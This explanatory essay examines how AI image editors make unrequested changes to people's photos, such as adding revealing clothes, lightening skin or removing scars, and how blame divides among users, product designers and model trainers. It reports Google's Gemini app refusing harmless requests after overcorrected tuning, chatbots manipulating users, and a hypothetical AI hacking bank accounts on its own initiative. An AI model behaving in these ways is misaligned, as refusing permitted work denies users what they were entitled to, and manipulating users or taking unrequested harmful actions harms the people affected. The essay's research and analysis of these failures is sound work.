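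These results are worrying because nobody had asked for less clothing or lighter skin, only for a higher quality score. We can't infer from them how strongly a commercial editor has inherited the same tendencies, because Abdel Magid and colleagues used small, fast models and changed the noise, whereas a company would usually retrain the model and might combine several scores. But the results show that a trainer could introduce a sexualised default at this stage even if the original training data were fine.

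#### Hidden rewriting of the request

Some products use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, adding visual detail that often improves the picture. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reproduces a standard instruction for the image model SANA1.5 to write an "Enhanced prompt" with detailed visual descriptions. A user who types "make this look professional" might get a picture based on a longer prompt that mentions flawless skin, without seeing those words.

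The clearest evidence that rewriting requests can cause stereotypes comes from scenes, not edited portraits. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten requests from three commercial systems. They then gave the original and rewritten requests from one system, OpenAI's GPT-Image, to two image models that don't rewrite requests. Kangaroos and the outback were typical of the Australian pictures only when the models used the rewritten requests, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones in the British pictures. India was a partial exception because the original requests also produced some stereotypes. The comparison covered only four English-speaking settings, but the method would work equally well for necklines or skin tone.

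#### The product's settings

The product designer decides how much of the picture the model has to invent. In *Extend photos with Generative Expand*, Adobe recommends the feature to "give more space to a tightly cropped subject". That is sensible for a photo of a vase, but when the subject is a woman, a tight crop gives the model the least evidence about her clothes.

The designer also controls the mask, the area the tool is allowed to redraw. If someone selects a stain on a collar and the tool enlarges the mask to blend the edges, it may also redraw part of the neck. A preset's hidden instructions can have a similar effect. For example, an "Enhance" button might send the model an instruction to smooth skin. In such cases, another product could use the same model without causing the same harm.

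#### Missing output checks

A company can also inspect the picture before the user sees it. When asked for an image of someone enjoying a picnic, an early version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced a muscular, nearly naked man, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. OpenAI trained a classifier to catch such images.

If the software doesn't check for alterations the model has made, they reach the user. The check also has to look for the right changes. A nudity filter would probably pass the speaker's neckline and would certainly pass a lighter face or a missing scar. To catch those, the software would have to compare the result with the original photo. That comparison isn't possible for the clothes added to an expanded headshot, but the software could at least warn the user that they are invented.

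### A default that a correction created

A harmful default can come from how a company tunes its tool, rather than from biased training data, as happened with Google's Gemini app. In February 2024, Google paused the app's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not return only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, including some about particular historical settings. The feature had also become too restrictive and refused some harmless requests.

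The original aim was reasonable, since a user who asks for "someone walking a dog" hasn't specified an ethnicity. A request for the signers of the US Declaration of Independence doesn't mention race either, but it leaves much less open because the signers were real people. Google's correction apparently treated some requests like this as if they were open. The resulting errors came from a deliberate adjustment, so fixing the training data alone might not have removed them.

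Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from Imagen 2, the image model underneath it, and said Google had done the tuning when it built the feature. He didn't specify whether this meant changing the model, rewriting requests or both. Google held both roles here, but the distinction would matter a great deal if another company had built the app, because the model trainer could have supplied a sound model and the product designer could have added the fault. A company also can't defend a harmful default merely by showing that it tried to reduce bias, because it has to test what the correction does.

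### How to trace the cause

Suppose the speaker complains and the events company wants to know where the neckline came from. An investigator would need the original photo, the exact crop, the text, the settings, the date and the model version. The version can be hard to establish because companies may update a model without changing its name. *Localize, Don't Beautify* recorded the date of every run for this reason.

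The natural first step is to rerun the same input. If plunging necklines keep appearing with an empty text box, the organiser's story is much more believable, and the cause lies somewhere in the tool. If they never appear, he may have typed something he has forgotten, somebody may have edited the picture by hand, or the company may have changed the model since. An exact repeat requires the same starting noise, which users often can't set. Of the five editing configurations in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, only Google's Nano Banana 2.1 had an option to set it.

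The investigator should therefore compare many samples. One plunging neckline shows only that the tool can produce one, while eight in twenty would show a strong tendency. Twenty modest results wouldn't rule out a problem, because a tool that adds plunging necklines 14% of the time would still produce none in twenty samples about 5% of the time. Even a much lower rate would matter in a product with millions of users.

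Next, the investigator can vary the crop. If the neckline disappears when the crop includes the shirt buttons, the model was filling a gap from learned patterns, and the product designer should explain why the tool accepted such a tight crop without a warning. If the shirt still changes when the buttons are visible, the tool is redrawing or ignoring parts of the original. Testing the same crop on photos of men in similar shirts would help show whether the default differs by gender.

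Running the model without the product's presets and hidden instructions helps show which company's work caused the change. If the neckline appears just as often, the likely source is the model trainer's data or tuning, and the product's checks are not removing it. If it disappears, the product's settings or rewriting are the more likely cause. The investigator has to keep the photo, mask and text the same, or the comparison means little. It is harder to tell whether the training data or the later tuning is responsible. The trainer could run a version of the model saved before the tuning, but outsiders usually have no access to one.

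Prompt rewriting needs its own test because it may happen even when a developer connects directly to a model. If the investigator can switch it off and the altered neckline no longer appears, the rewriting was at least part of the cause. If she can't switch it off, she can follow Urman and colleagues and run the original and rewritten prompts on a model that doesn't rewrite them. This shows what effect the added words can have, though not exactly what effect they had in the original product. It also requires the company to reveal the rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system but couldn't because its rewritten prompts were no longer accessible.

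Wilson carried out part of this procedure for Purcell's photo, but he didn't test Firefly outside Photoshop, so we can't tell from his results whether the fault lay in the model or in the product around it. Adobe made both and could have run that comparison. Nobody can run even the simplest of these tests for Elizabeth Laraki's photo without knowing which tool was used.

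## How often does it happen, and to whom?

We can't tell from press reports how common unrequested alterations are. Georgie Purcell, Elizabeth Laraki and Rhiannon Morgan noticed changes to their pictures and said so publicly, but we don't know how many people missed a similar change, or how many edits went well. To get a rate, someone has to run a tool on a known number of photos and count the failures. Researchers have done this for skin tone and hair. There is much less evidence on revealing clothes, and nobody appears to have published a count for generative expand as people use it today.

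The answer also depends on what researchers count. Suppose the organiser's tool draws a plunging neckline in one picture out of ten. That harms the speaker only if the organiser prints one of those pictures. Researchers can measure how often a model produces a bad picture by running it thousands of times, but they rarely see which pictures users keep. If users catch most of the obvious failures, far fewer will reach the public. Users are less likely to catch skin that is one shade too light, especially if they have never met the person.

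### Lighter skin

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (February 2026) provides the most direct evidence on skin tone. The researchers chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They made the same 20 edit requests for each portrait in three models that anyone can download (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit), which produced 5,040 edited pictures.

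Ten of the requests gave the person an occupation, such as senior executive or cleaner. The other ten involved disability, ageing or hardship, such as showing the person as a wheelchair user or near a priority seating sign. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender. But the researchers wrote the requests to provoke stereotypes, and a few encourage a flattering picture, such as the one for a "polished" fashion model, so the results may not apply to someone who only wants a new background.

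Two AI models that can interpret images, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with the original. They scored skin tone from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change and anything higher meant lighter skin. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the results had lighter skin. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

Even the White portraits often came out lighter, so some of the lightening is probably a general tendency. An editor asked for a senior executive may add bright studio lighting, and the scale doesn't clearly separate brighter light from paler skin. Lighting is a less convincing explanation for changes in apparent race, which the judges scored separately. They saw at least an ambiguous change in 14% of the results for Indian portraits and 1% of those for White portraits. The rate was highest for Indian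 portraits with FLUX.2-dev and for Southeast Asian portraits with Qwen-Image-Edit. White portraits had the lowest rate with all three editors, so a company that tested its editor mainly on White employees would have seen almost none of these changes.

The researchers checked the automated scores by asking 30 people to rate 500 of the pictures, with three people rating each. The average skin-tone score from people was between 3.18 and 3.22, depending on the editor, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the automated judges for the same pictures. People also saw lightening, and the amount differed significantly between racial groups, but the average shift they saw was only about a third as large. The range of 62% to 71% comes from the automated judges, and human raters would probably have produced a lower one. Measuring skin colour directly would help to show whose scores are more accurate.

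Another weakness is that each racial group consists of only twelve portraits, although the researchers edited each one 60 times. They warn against treating their percentages as estimates of how often this happens in the population. The comparison between groups is more useful, because they used the same requests for every portrait.

A supplementary test on gender is less convincing. The researchers gave two of the editors photos of a man and a woman along with sentences about occupations. They report that 84% and 86% of the results moved towards the gender stereotype for the job. However, most of the sentences contained a pronoun that matched the stereotype. In one, a chief thanked a nurse because "she gave excellent care". An editor that produced a female nurse from that sentence may have followed the pronoun, in which case the user had effectively requested the change.

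#### Describing the person first

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* also covers a remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. The researchers had Gemini describe seven aspects of each original portrait, including skin tone, face shape and hair, and put a summary before the editing request. One summary included an instruction to maintain the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The summaries described visible features and avoided racial labels, which might themselves have triggered a stereotype.

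The researchers reported the effect in detail for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed apparent race the most. Its race-change score, which runs from 1 to 5, fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 1.23 for Indian ones, but only 0.06 for White ones, where there had been little to correct.

These reductions look too large. The seven groups were about the same size, and their reductions average 0.87 points. But FLUX.2-dev's average score before the remedy was 1.62, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could have fallen by at most 0.62. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Human raters also saw less unwanted change with the descriptions, so the remedy probably helps, but we can't be sure how much.

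It also made the editors carry out the requests less fully, lowering that score by an average of 0.43 points on another five-point scale. For example, a user who wants to look like a surgeon might keep her own face but appear in an incomplete operating theatre.

Users could type these descriptions themselves, but the researchers object that this would put the most work on the people whose portraits the editors already treat worst. Users would also have to know about the problem. A product designer is in a much better position to add the descriptions, because the software already has the photo and can generate them automatically, as the researchers did.

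### Counting the extra changes

Nair and colleagues ran a much larger test, on about a million images, to count overedits, the changes an editor makes beyond the one requested. They took 1,066 photos from two public collections of celebrity faces, CelebA and CelebSET, and tested six editors. Each photo went through sequences of four short requests, such as "Add round glasses" and then "Add a bucket hat", with the editor applying each request after the first to its own previous result.

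The researchers recorded the overedits in what they call an overediting matrix, a table with 35 rows and 35 columns. Each row stands for a change the user might request, and each column for a change the editor might make. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label eight features of the picture before and after every edit: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, beard, moustache, hat, glasses and the direction of the head. Suppose a user asks for red hair, and the editor gives the man red hair and stubble. The stubble is an overedit, so the researchers add one to the cell where the "red hair" row meets the "stubble" column.

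After many edits, the fullest cells in the matrix show which unrequested changes tend to accompany which requests. Several AI editors often added a handlebar moustache when asked for mutton chops, and straightened people's hair when asked for a bob. A single overediting score could not have shown this. A model trainer could use the matrix to decide what to fix, and might, for example, add photos of curly bobs to the training data.

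On average, the editors made about 25 overedits per 100 requests, but they differed a great deal:

| Editor | Overedits per 100 requests, CelebA | Overedits per 100 requests, CelebSET |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Kontext-Pro | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-Edit | 21.6 | 27.9 |
| Flux-Dev | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | Not tested | 17.8 |

Flux-Dev raises the average. Its trainer optimised it for generating new pictures, and it often turned the celebrities into cartoons. Without it, the average is about 17 overedits per 100 requests on CelebA and 21 on CelebSET. One edit can contain several overedits, so a rate of 25 per 100 doesn't mean that a quarter of the edits contained one. For example, when Flux-Dev edited the hair of dark-skinned men, it made 107 overedits per 100 requests.

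The count depends on Gemini describing the pictures correctly. In a check on 300 images, its descriptions matched those of human annotators for about 80% of the features. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, because if Gemini labels wavy hair "straight" both before and after an edit, the matrix stays the same. But if it labels the same hair differently after the edit, the researchers record an overedit that never happened. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often that occurred.

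#### Men and older people

Nearly all the editors made more overedits on men than on women. On CelebA, for example, Kontext-Pro made 25.5 overedits per 100 hair requests on men and 14.7 on women. Dark-skinned men usually had the highest rate. On CelebSET, which has labels for skin tone, Nano Banana made 32.1 overedits per 100 hair requests on dark-skinned men and no more than 15.3 on any other group. One exception was Nano Banana's handling of hats and glasses, where dark-skinned women had the highest rate, at 50.3.

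The matrix covers different changes from those in the Purcell and Laraki cases, so this result may seem surprising. Two of its eight features are beards and moustaches, so an editor can make more countable mistakes on a man's face. The matrix has no column for make-up, smoother skin or clothing, where one might expect women to fare worse. Nair and colleagues left out make-up because it is hard to identify reliably.

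Facial hair can't easily explain why dark-skinned men had higher rates than light-skinned men. But CelebSET included only 16 dark-skinned men, in 95 photos, so a few unusual beards could have affected the result, however many times the researchers edited each photo.

Older people also had more overedits in most of the tests. On CelebA, Nano Banana made 20.0 overedits per 100 hair requests for older faces and 13.4 for younger ones. This comparison is more reliable than the one on CelebSET because the tests used 116 older people from CelebA and only eight from CelebSET.

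### Why the two studies differ on skin tone

The two studies appear to disagree about how editors treat dark skin. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, all three editors changed non-White portraits more. Nair and colleagues also found more overedits on dark-skinned men, but only Flux-Dev was consistently worse at preserving the likeness of people with dark skin. The likeness result alone could suggest that the better editors have largely solved the problem.

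The results differ mainly because of what the researchers measured. The overediting matrix has no column for skin tone. If an editor adds the requested hat to a Black man and also makes his face two shades lighter, the matrix records no overedit. The likeness score comes from a face recognition program that compares the edited face with other photos of the same celebrity. Such programs need to recognise people in different lighting, so a lighter face may hardly reduce the score.

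The requests also differed. There is little reason to alter someone's skin when the user asks for a bucket hat. A request for a senior executive leaves much more of the person's appearance unspecified, and the model may have learned to associate executives with White faces.

The choice of photos may also matter. The image editors' training data may have included many photos of the celebrities, which could make those faces easier to preserve. The 84 portraits came from FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by race. An unknown conference speaker is probably more like the people in FairFace than like a film star.

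Both sets of results could therefore be correct. The same edit can leave a person recognisable, with the right hair and glasses, and still lighten her skin. Researchers could find out how often ordinary requests do this by running the hat and hair requests on a large set of non-celebrity portraits and measuring skin colour directly.

In a dispute, a company could truthfully say that its editor preserves likeness about equally well for people with light and dark skin, but that would not answer a complaint about lightened skin. Evidence on that complaint would have to come from a test that can detect skin lightening.

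### Scars and other visible differences

Neither of these studies scored the removal of scars or birthmarks. In October 2026, BBC Wales tested five AI tools on photos of people with visible differences, a term that includes scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. According to Tech Times UK, the testers told each tool to "make this person normal". In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible difference but left the person's clothes and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photo, Gemini also refused, but ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

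The request "Make this person normal" implies that something is wrong with the person and asks the tool to correct it. A tool that removes a scar in response is doing roughly what the user asked, however unpleasant that is. The BBC's results therefore show which insulting edits these companies allowed, not how often a tool erases a scar when the user asks for something else.

The testers never specified what "normal" meant, so the tests do show something about default behaviour. Three of the tools produced a face without the visible difference. The same could happen to users who would never type such a request, if a preset's hidden instructions contain similar words.

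Jaymie Thomas, a co-founder of AI Wales, attributed the results to training material, in which some kinds of faces appear much more often than others. That is plausible, and it suggests that neutral requests could cause the same problem, but the BBC's tests can't confirm either point. A better test would be to ask for a new background in photos of people with and without scars, then count how many scars disappeared. The charity Changing Faces says around five million people in the UK have a visible difference, so even a low rate of these alterations could affect many of them.

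### Revealing clothes

The test closest to the speaker's case is also the oldest. In *Image Representations Learned with Unsupervised Pre-training Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan had iGPT, an early image model from OpenAI, complete portraits cropped below the neck. For women, 53% of the completed pictures showed a bikini or a low-cut top. For men, 43% showed a suit or other work clothes. The sample was small and the model is long obsolete, so these percentages are weak evidence about the tools people use now. But the task was almost the same as in the organiser's poster, where the model also had to generate a body below an existing head.

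No published study appears to have repeated this test on a current generative expand tool. Cam Wilson's experiment for Crikey comes closest, but it involved only six politicians and one version of Photoshop. We therefore don't know how often today's tools add revealing clothes to images of women, or whether the rate has fallen since 2024.

A more recent study measured sexualised output from models that create pictures from text alone. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, generated 5,984 pictures of people with two models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite. The requests described men, women and non-binary people in flattering, neutral or unflattering terms. Sixty women and non-binary social media users in the UK then rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people scoring each picture on a six-point scale from safe for work to not safe for work.

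About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of that scale. Dinkar and colleagues summarise this as 22% of the images containing explicit content, which is too strong, because a rating of four could mean a tight dress. The figure is still high, given that the researchers did not try to get around the models' safety training. F-Lite was trained only on pictures labelled safe for work, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from the other model's. A company that filters nudity out of its training data therefore still has to check what the model produces.

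Contrary to what the Purcell case might suggest, pictures of women from neutral requests were rated among the least sexualised. Unflattering descriptions, such as "overweight", led to more sexualised pictures of women, men and non-binary people, and flattering descriptions did the same for men. The requests asked for full-length photos, so the models had to invent all the clothing, as an expand tool must do below the collar in a headshot. But these models had no original photo to match, and someone expanding a headshot wouldn't describe the person's features, so the 22% can't serve as an estimate for generative expand.

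Raters in Dinkar and colleagues' study also put 74% of the people in the pictures between 18 and 34, and 86.5% in the three lightest of six skin types. This fits with the lightening in edited portraits. A model that draws young, light-skinned people when the request doesn't specify age or skin tone may change a real portrait in the same direction when it redraws the face. The study didn't test this, and its models were different from the ones that edited the portraits.

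The missing test of generative expand would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would crop headshots of many women and men at several heights, then expand each one repeatedly with the text box empty. People who didn't know the purpose of the study could then rate how revealing the clothes were. The sample would have to be large, because even if 300 independent expansions of women's photos produced no revealing clothes, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. The company that makes the tool could run the test most easily, since it pays the least for each picture and knows which version of the model it is using.

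Adobe also had a reason to check its model. Porter and colleagues argue that people deserve blame only if they were in a position to foresee the harm. Steed and Caliskan published their results almost three years before Nine broadcast Purcell's picture. The paper doesn't show that Adobe knew what its own, quite different model would do, but a company building a tool to extend photos of people could have read it and checked. We can't reasonably expect a conference organiser to have read it.

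## When is the user to blame?

A conference organiser can be at fault for a harmfully altered poster even if he has never read a study of image models. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame, this depends on whether he had some control over the outcome, knew of the danger or had a duty to find out, and had a fair chance to act differently.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, discuss a model by the psychologist Mark Alicke that separates three kinds of control: acting freely, contributing to the result, and wanting or foreseeing it. The organiser acted freely and contributed, but he neither wanted nor expected a plunging neckline, so any blame must depend on what he should have foreseen or noticed.

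Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harms involving generative AI. The participants said who had contributed to the harm, who had an obligation to prevent it and who could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. A contributor with more of the obligation and ability to prevent the harm than another received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But contributors in the same position often received quite different shares, so the conditions are a better guide to who deserves more blame than to how much.

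### Three users

A designer in a television newsroom has the most control and the strictest duty. She picks the source photo, the crop and the tool, and knows viewers will take the result for a real photo. When Thomson discussed the Purcell case, he cited the Australian journalists' code of ethics, which calls for pictures that are "true and accurate" and for disclosure of any manipulation likely to mislead. A graphic designer may not count as a journalist, but that hardly excuses the station that broadcasts her work.

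Whether the designer knew what the tool might do is more debatable. Photoshop's expand tool was only a few months old when Nine used it on Purcell's photo, and a designer might have expected it to extend a dress without redesigning it. Still, anyone who starts using a new tool on news pictures has good reason to find out what it does, and so do their managers. Thomson interviewed photo editors and people in similar roles, and learned that some outlets barred staff from generating any content with AI, while others allowed it only for non-realistic illustrations. A newsroom that followed either rule would not have expanded a politician's photo. If the managers had no rule and no second check, they deserve a good part of the blame that might otherwise fall on the designer.

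Suppose a student volunteers to run a conference's social media account in the evenings. No professional code applies to her, and she may know only that the button makes a picture taller. She still has a fair chance to act differently, because she can usually delay a poster by a day and quickly email the speaker. She deserves mild blame if she publishes an obviously sexualised picture, and more if someone had warned her about the tool. She is hard to blame for missing a slight lightening of the speaker's skin.

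The third user uploads a selfie to a dating app, which alters it automatically, as Tinder's Photo Enhance did. She had no reason to expect the edit and no chance to stop it. If the app notifies her and she ignores the message, she has been a little careless, but the harm is mostly to herself, and the company could have asked her first. But if she sees the new teeth, likes them and keeps the photo, she has adopted the alteration, and a date who feels misled can fairly complain to her.

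### The case against the user

Nine's designer and the conference organiser both saw the altered picture before the public did. Noticing a bare midriff doesn't require an understanding of diffusion models. They could have compared the picture with the original photo or emailed the person depicted. The user was also the last person who could stop the picture from being published.

The case for blaming the user is stronger still when the user is a professional publisher, because checking pictures is part of the job. The television network Nine accepted this in its apology, printed in B&T's *Any Changes Would Have Required Human Intervention* (2024), in which its news director said that the picture "did not meet the high editorial standards we have". A station that claims such standards can't hold its software responsible for meeting them.

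Some people expect users to know the limits of whatever AI they use. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants read about several situations in which an AI behaved badly, and some participants also blamed the human in each one. Those who knew more about AI often pointed to poor prompting, and one complained that the person "did not give clear parameters". That criticism is weaker when the product lets people leave the text box blank, as Photoshop does. A user who follows the product's instructions hasn't obviously done anything wrong by giving no parameters.

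### What "human intervention and approval" proves

B&T took Adobe's phrase "human intervention and approval" to mean that AI could have made the changes but that Nine's staff were ultimately responsible for them.

Approval shows that someone had a chance to notice the midriff, but not that anyone wanted it. Research on defaults helps explain the difference. In *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025) told 120 American adults about schoolchildren choosing between broccoli and chocolate after the parents had marked one of the foods as the default. Participants then rated each child's taste from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). A child who took broccoli scored 1.43 when chocolate was the default and 2.05 when broccoli was. The second score indicates a weaker preference for broccoli, since the parents' choice of default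 gave another explanation for taking it.

For chocolate, the default made almost no difference. Both children scored about 3.85, presumably because participants assumed most children would want chocolate anyway. So accepting a default is weak evidence of a preference when something else explains the acceptance, and stronger evidence when the person probably wanted that option already. Liu and colleagues measured what observers infer, not what choosers want, but the inference is sensible.

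At Nine, the need for a taller picture is enough to explain the click, without any wish for a crop top. But if the tool offered three versions and the designer rejected two with a full dress, her choice would be good evidence that she wanted the crop top. So would a record showing that she generated new versions until a midriff appeared, but nobody has published such a record for Purcell's photo.

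Adobe's reply still gives some reason to blame Nine. It supports the claim that Nine failed to check the image, and a careless person can be at fault without wanting the result.

### How defaults and automation weaken control

A fair chance to act differently matters less if the product steers people towards one choice. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with a total of 73,675 participants. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. With two options, people chose the preselected one about 27% more often. Suppose half of an app's users would tick an empty "expand image" box. With an effect of 0.68, roughly three quarters would leave the box ticked if it started that way.

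The results varied a lot, and in two of the studies a default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. We therefore can't use the average to predict how many users of a particular photo app would untick a box. The average also measures only the effect of default settings. A ticked box can explain why the organiser's tool generated new content when he wanted to resize a picture, but not why the new content was a plunging neckline, or why he kept it.

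People may have good reasons for leaving a setting alone. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that defaults work partly because they reveal policymakers' attitudes, so people can take a default as a recommendation. A user may likewise assume that the company knows its software and ticked the box because expanding an image is usually a good idea. That makes the user's trust more reasonable and the product designer more responsible. The effect should be weaker for a user who suspects that the company is just promoting its new AI feature, since Liu and colleagues expect people to discount a default set by someone they don't trust.

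Time pressure can also make a user less to blame. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. A newsroom designer working ten minutes before a bulletin therefore has a better excuse than a volunteer with a week to spare, though the designer has the stricter duty. Her employer sets the deadlines, so it can't rely on that excuse as easily.

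Research on automation gives another reason to doubt human checks. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, reviews aviation studies showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that rarely used skills fade. Users of image tools could become less attentive too. After 49 good expansions in a row, a user learns that careful checking is mostly a waste of time, and may barely glance at the fiftieth. But the comparison with pilots is limited, because a person checking a poster doesn't have to stay alert for hours.

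### The moral crumple zone

Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Porter and colleagues also use. It describes a person who takes the blame when a technology fails, which protects the technology's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps they should have left running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but they were working with wrong information from a badly designed control room.

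The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, comes closer to Adobe's argument. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the confused pilots pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. An approval button can have the same effect. If clicking it makes every published picture the user's decision, no picture can count as the software's failure, however often the software puts women in crop tops.

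The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose, so the technician had no way of knowing. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish adds that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a highly publicised event. Adobe and Nine made their main statements within about a day, before anyone outside Nine could have examined the file.

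A critic could object that the idea lets anyone who carelessly publishes a bad picture blame the system. The objection is a good one in the organiser's case, because the picture in front of him was exactly the one that went to print, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had no accurate view of the reactor's condition.

Elish writes that it is "of course reasonable to hold humans accountable", since machines can't be held to account in the same way. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's. Blaming the organiser for failing to look at the neckline doesn't clear the product designer. Likewise, the safety driver's negligence only partly explains Uber's fatal crash, because the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

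A user who blames the tool may be making an excuse, or may be a real crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the tool's failure. To tell which, we can ask whether a reasonable check would have caught the alteration. Anyone who glanced at Laraki's photo would have noticed the underwear, but they might not have noticed the missing redness in Rhiannon Morgan's unless they knew her.

### How people divide the blame in experiments

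Carro and Lagnado tested how much a user's request affects blame. They told about 160 people in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user scored 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack on its own, the user scored 49.7 and the AI 73.7.

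The second version resembles an unrequested alteration, since the user set a harmless goal and the software supplied the harmful part. Participants blamed that user much less, but a score of almost 50 is still considerable blame. They might have blamed the organiser more, because the user in the story had no chance to see and approve the hack beforehand.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that built the AI to the story. In one version, the company had skipped its security tests and the user had left the AI running unsupervised. Participants' ratings of the user were lower than in the story without the company, even though the user now looked more careless. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. If people judge real cases the same way, they will blame the user more when nobody mentions the company. This could have affected the employee who expanded Laraki's photo,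 because the public never learned which tool she used.

Many people put some of the blame on the AI itself, which can't pay anyone. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of the mock jurors whose answers passed the checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%, even though the AI was the company's own product.

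How often blame shifted to the user or the victim depends on what should have happened to the AI's share. If the company should have absorbed all of it, some went to the user or the victim instead in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If the remaining shares should have grown in proportion, which in the example would give the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%, then the user or the victim received more than their proportional share in 27% of the answers. The lower figure is safer to rely on, but even it may include some people who just changed their minds, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

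None of the four stories involved an altered picture, but the results suggest that "the AI did it" is a risky defence for a user, since people may assign the AI's share of the blame to him. The defence is also risky for the speaker, because a juror might fault them for supplying a headshot that stopped at the collar.

People seem much more lenient towards a user when the design works against that user. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) covers chatbots that manipulate the people who talk to them. In a scenario where a chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. In another, about opaque reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. The dating app user with the altered selfie is in a similar position, but the organiser isn't, because his poster harmed someone else. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in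 a "grey area", so a warning can make a company seem less clearly responsible even if it doesn't change the product.

### What terms of service can and cannot do

Companies also use their terms of service to assign responsibility in advance. Tinder states that users are "ultimately responsible" for their uploads. xAI's terms for Grok go further, banning users from undressing real people or "otherwise altering a real person's image or likeness" to show them in an intimate or sexual context, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The terms also contain an indemnification clause, in which users promise to cover certain costs that the company incurs because of their actions.

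Such terms can be harsh on someone who asked for nothing improper. The quoted ban doesn't mention intent. If a tool with the same rule added visible underwear to a speaker's photo, the company could argue that the organiser had broken the rule by making the picture taller. Under a broad indemnification clause, it might ask him to pay for a lawsuit over its own model's default behaviour. A court might well refuse to make him pay, but the threat alone could discourage a user from saying publicly what the tool did.

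The terms give the company very little protection against a depicted person who never agreed to them. The organiser can't sign away the speaker's right to sue the company. If she wins, the indemnification clause at most lets the company try to recover the money from him. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) brought a class action against xAI on behalf of three people whose photographs had been turned into sexual abuse images of children. The firm accuses xAI of knowingly designing and marketing a generator that could produce such images. Such a claim doesn't depend on any agreement between the victims and xAI.

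The position is less clear if the depicted person has an account with the same company. The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over images that she said Grok had made of her without her consent. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), xAI sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by bringing her case in New York, and she called this "jurisdictional bullying".

KQED reported on a similar dispute between xAI and three X users who are suing it. The company said that each of them had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms and then kept using their accounts, which the terms treat as consent. The users' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. One of the three had opened his account in 2009, before Grok existed. Even if xAI wins these arguments, that won't settle who was at fault for the picture, because a clause about where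 to sue only determines which court hears the case.

### xAI's suit against a user

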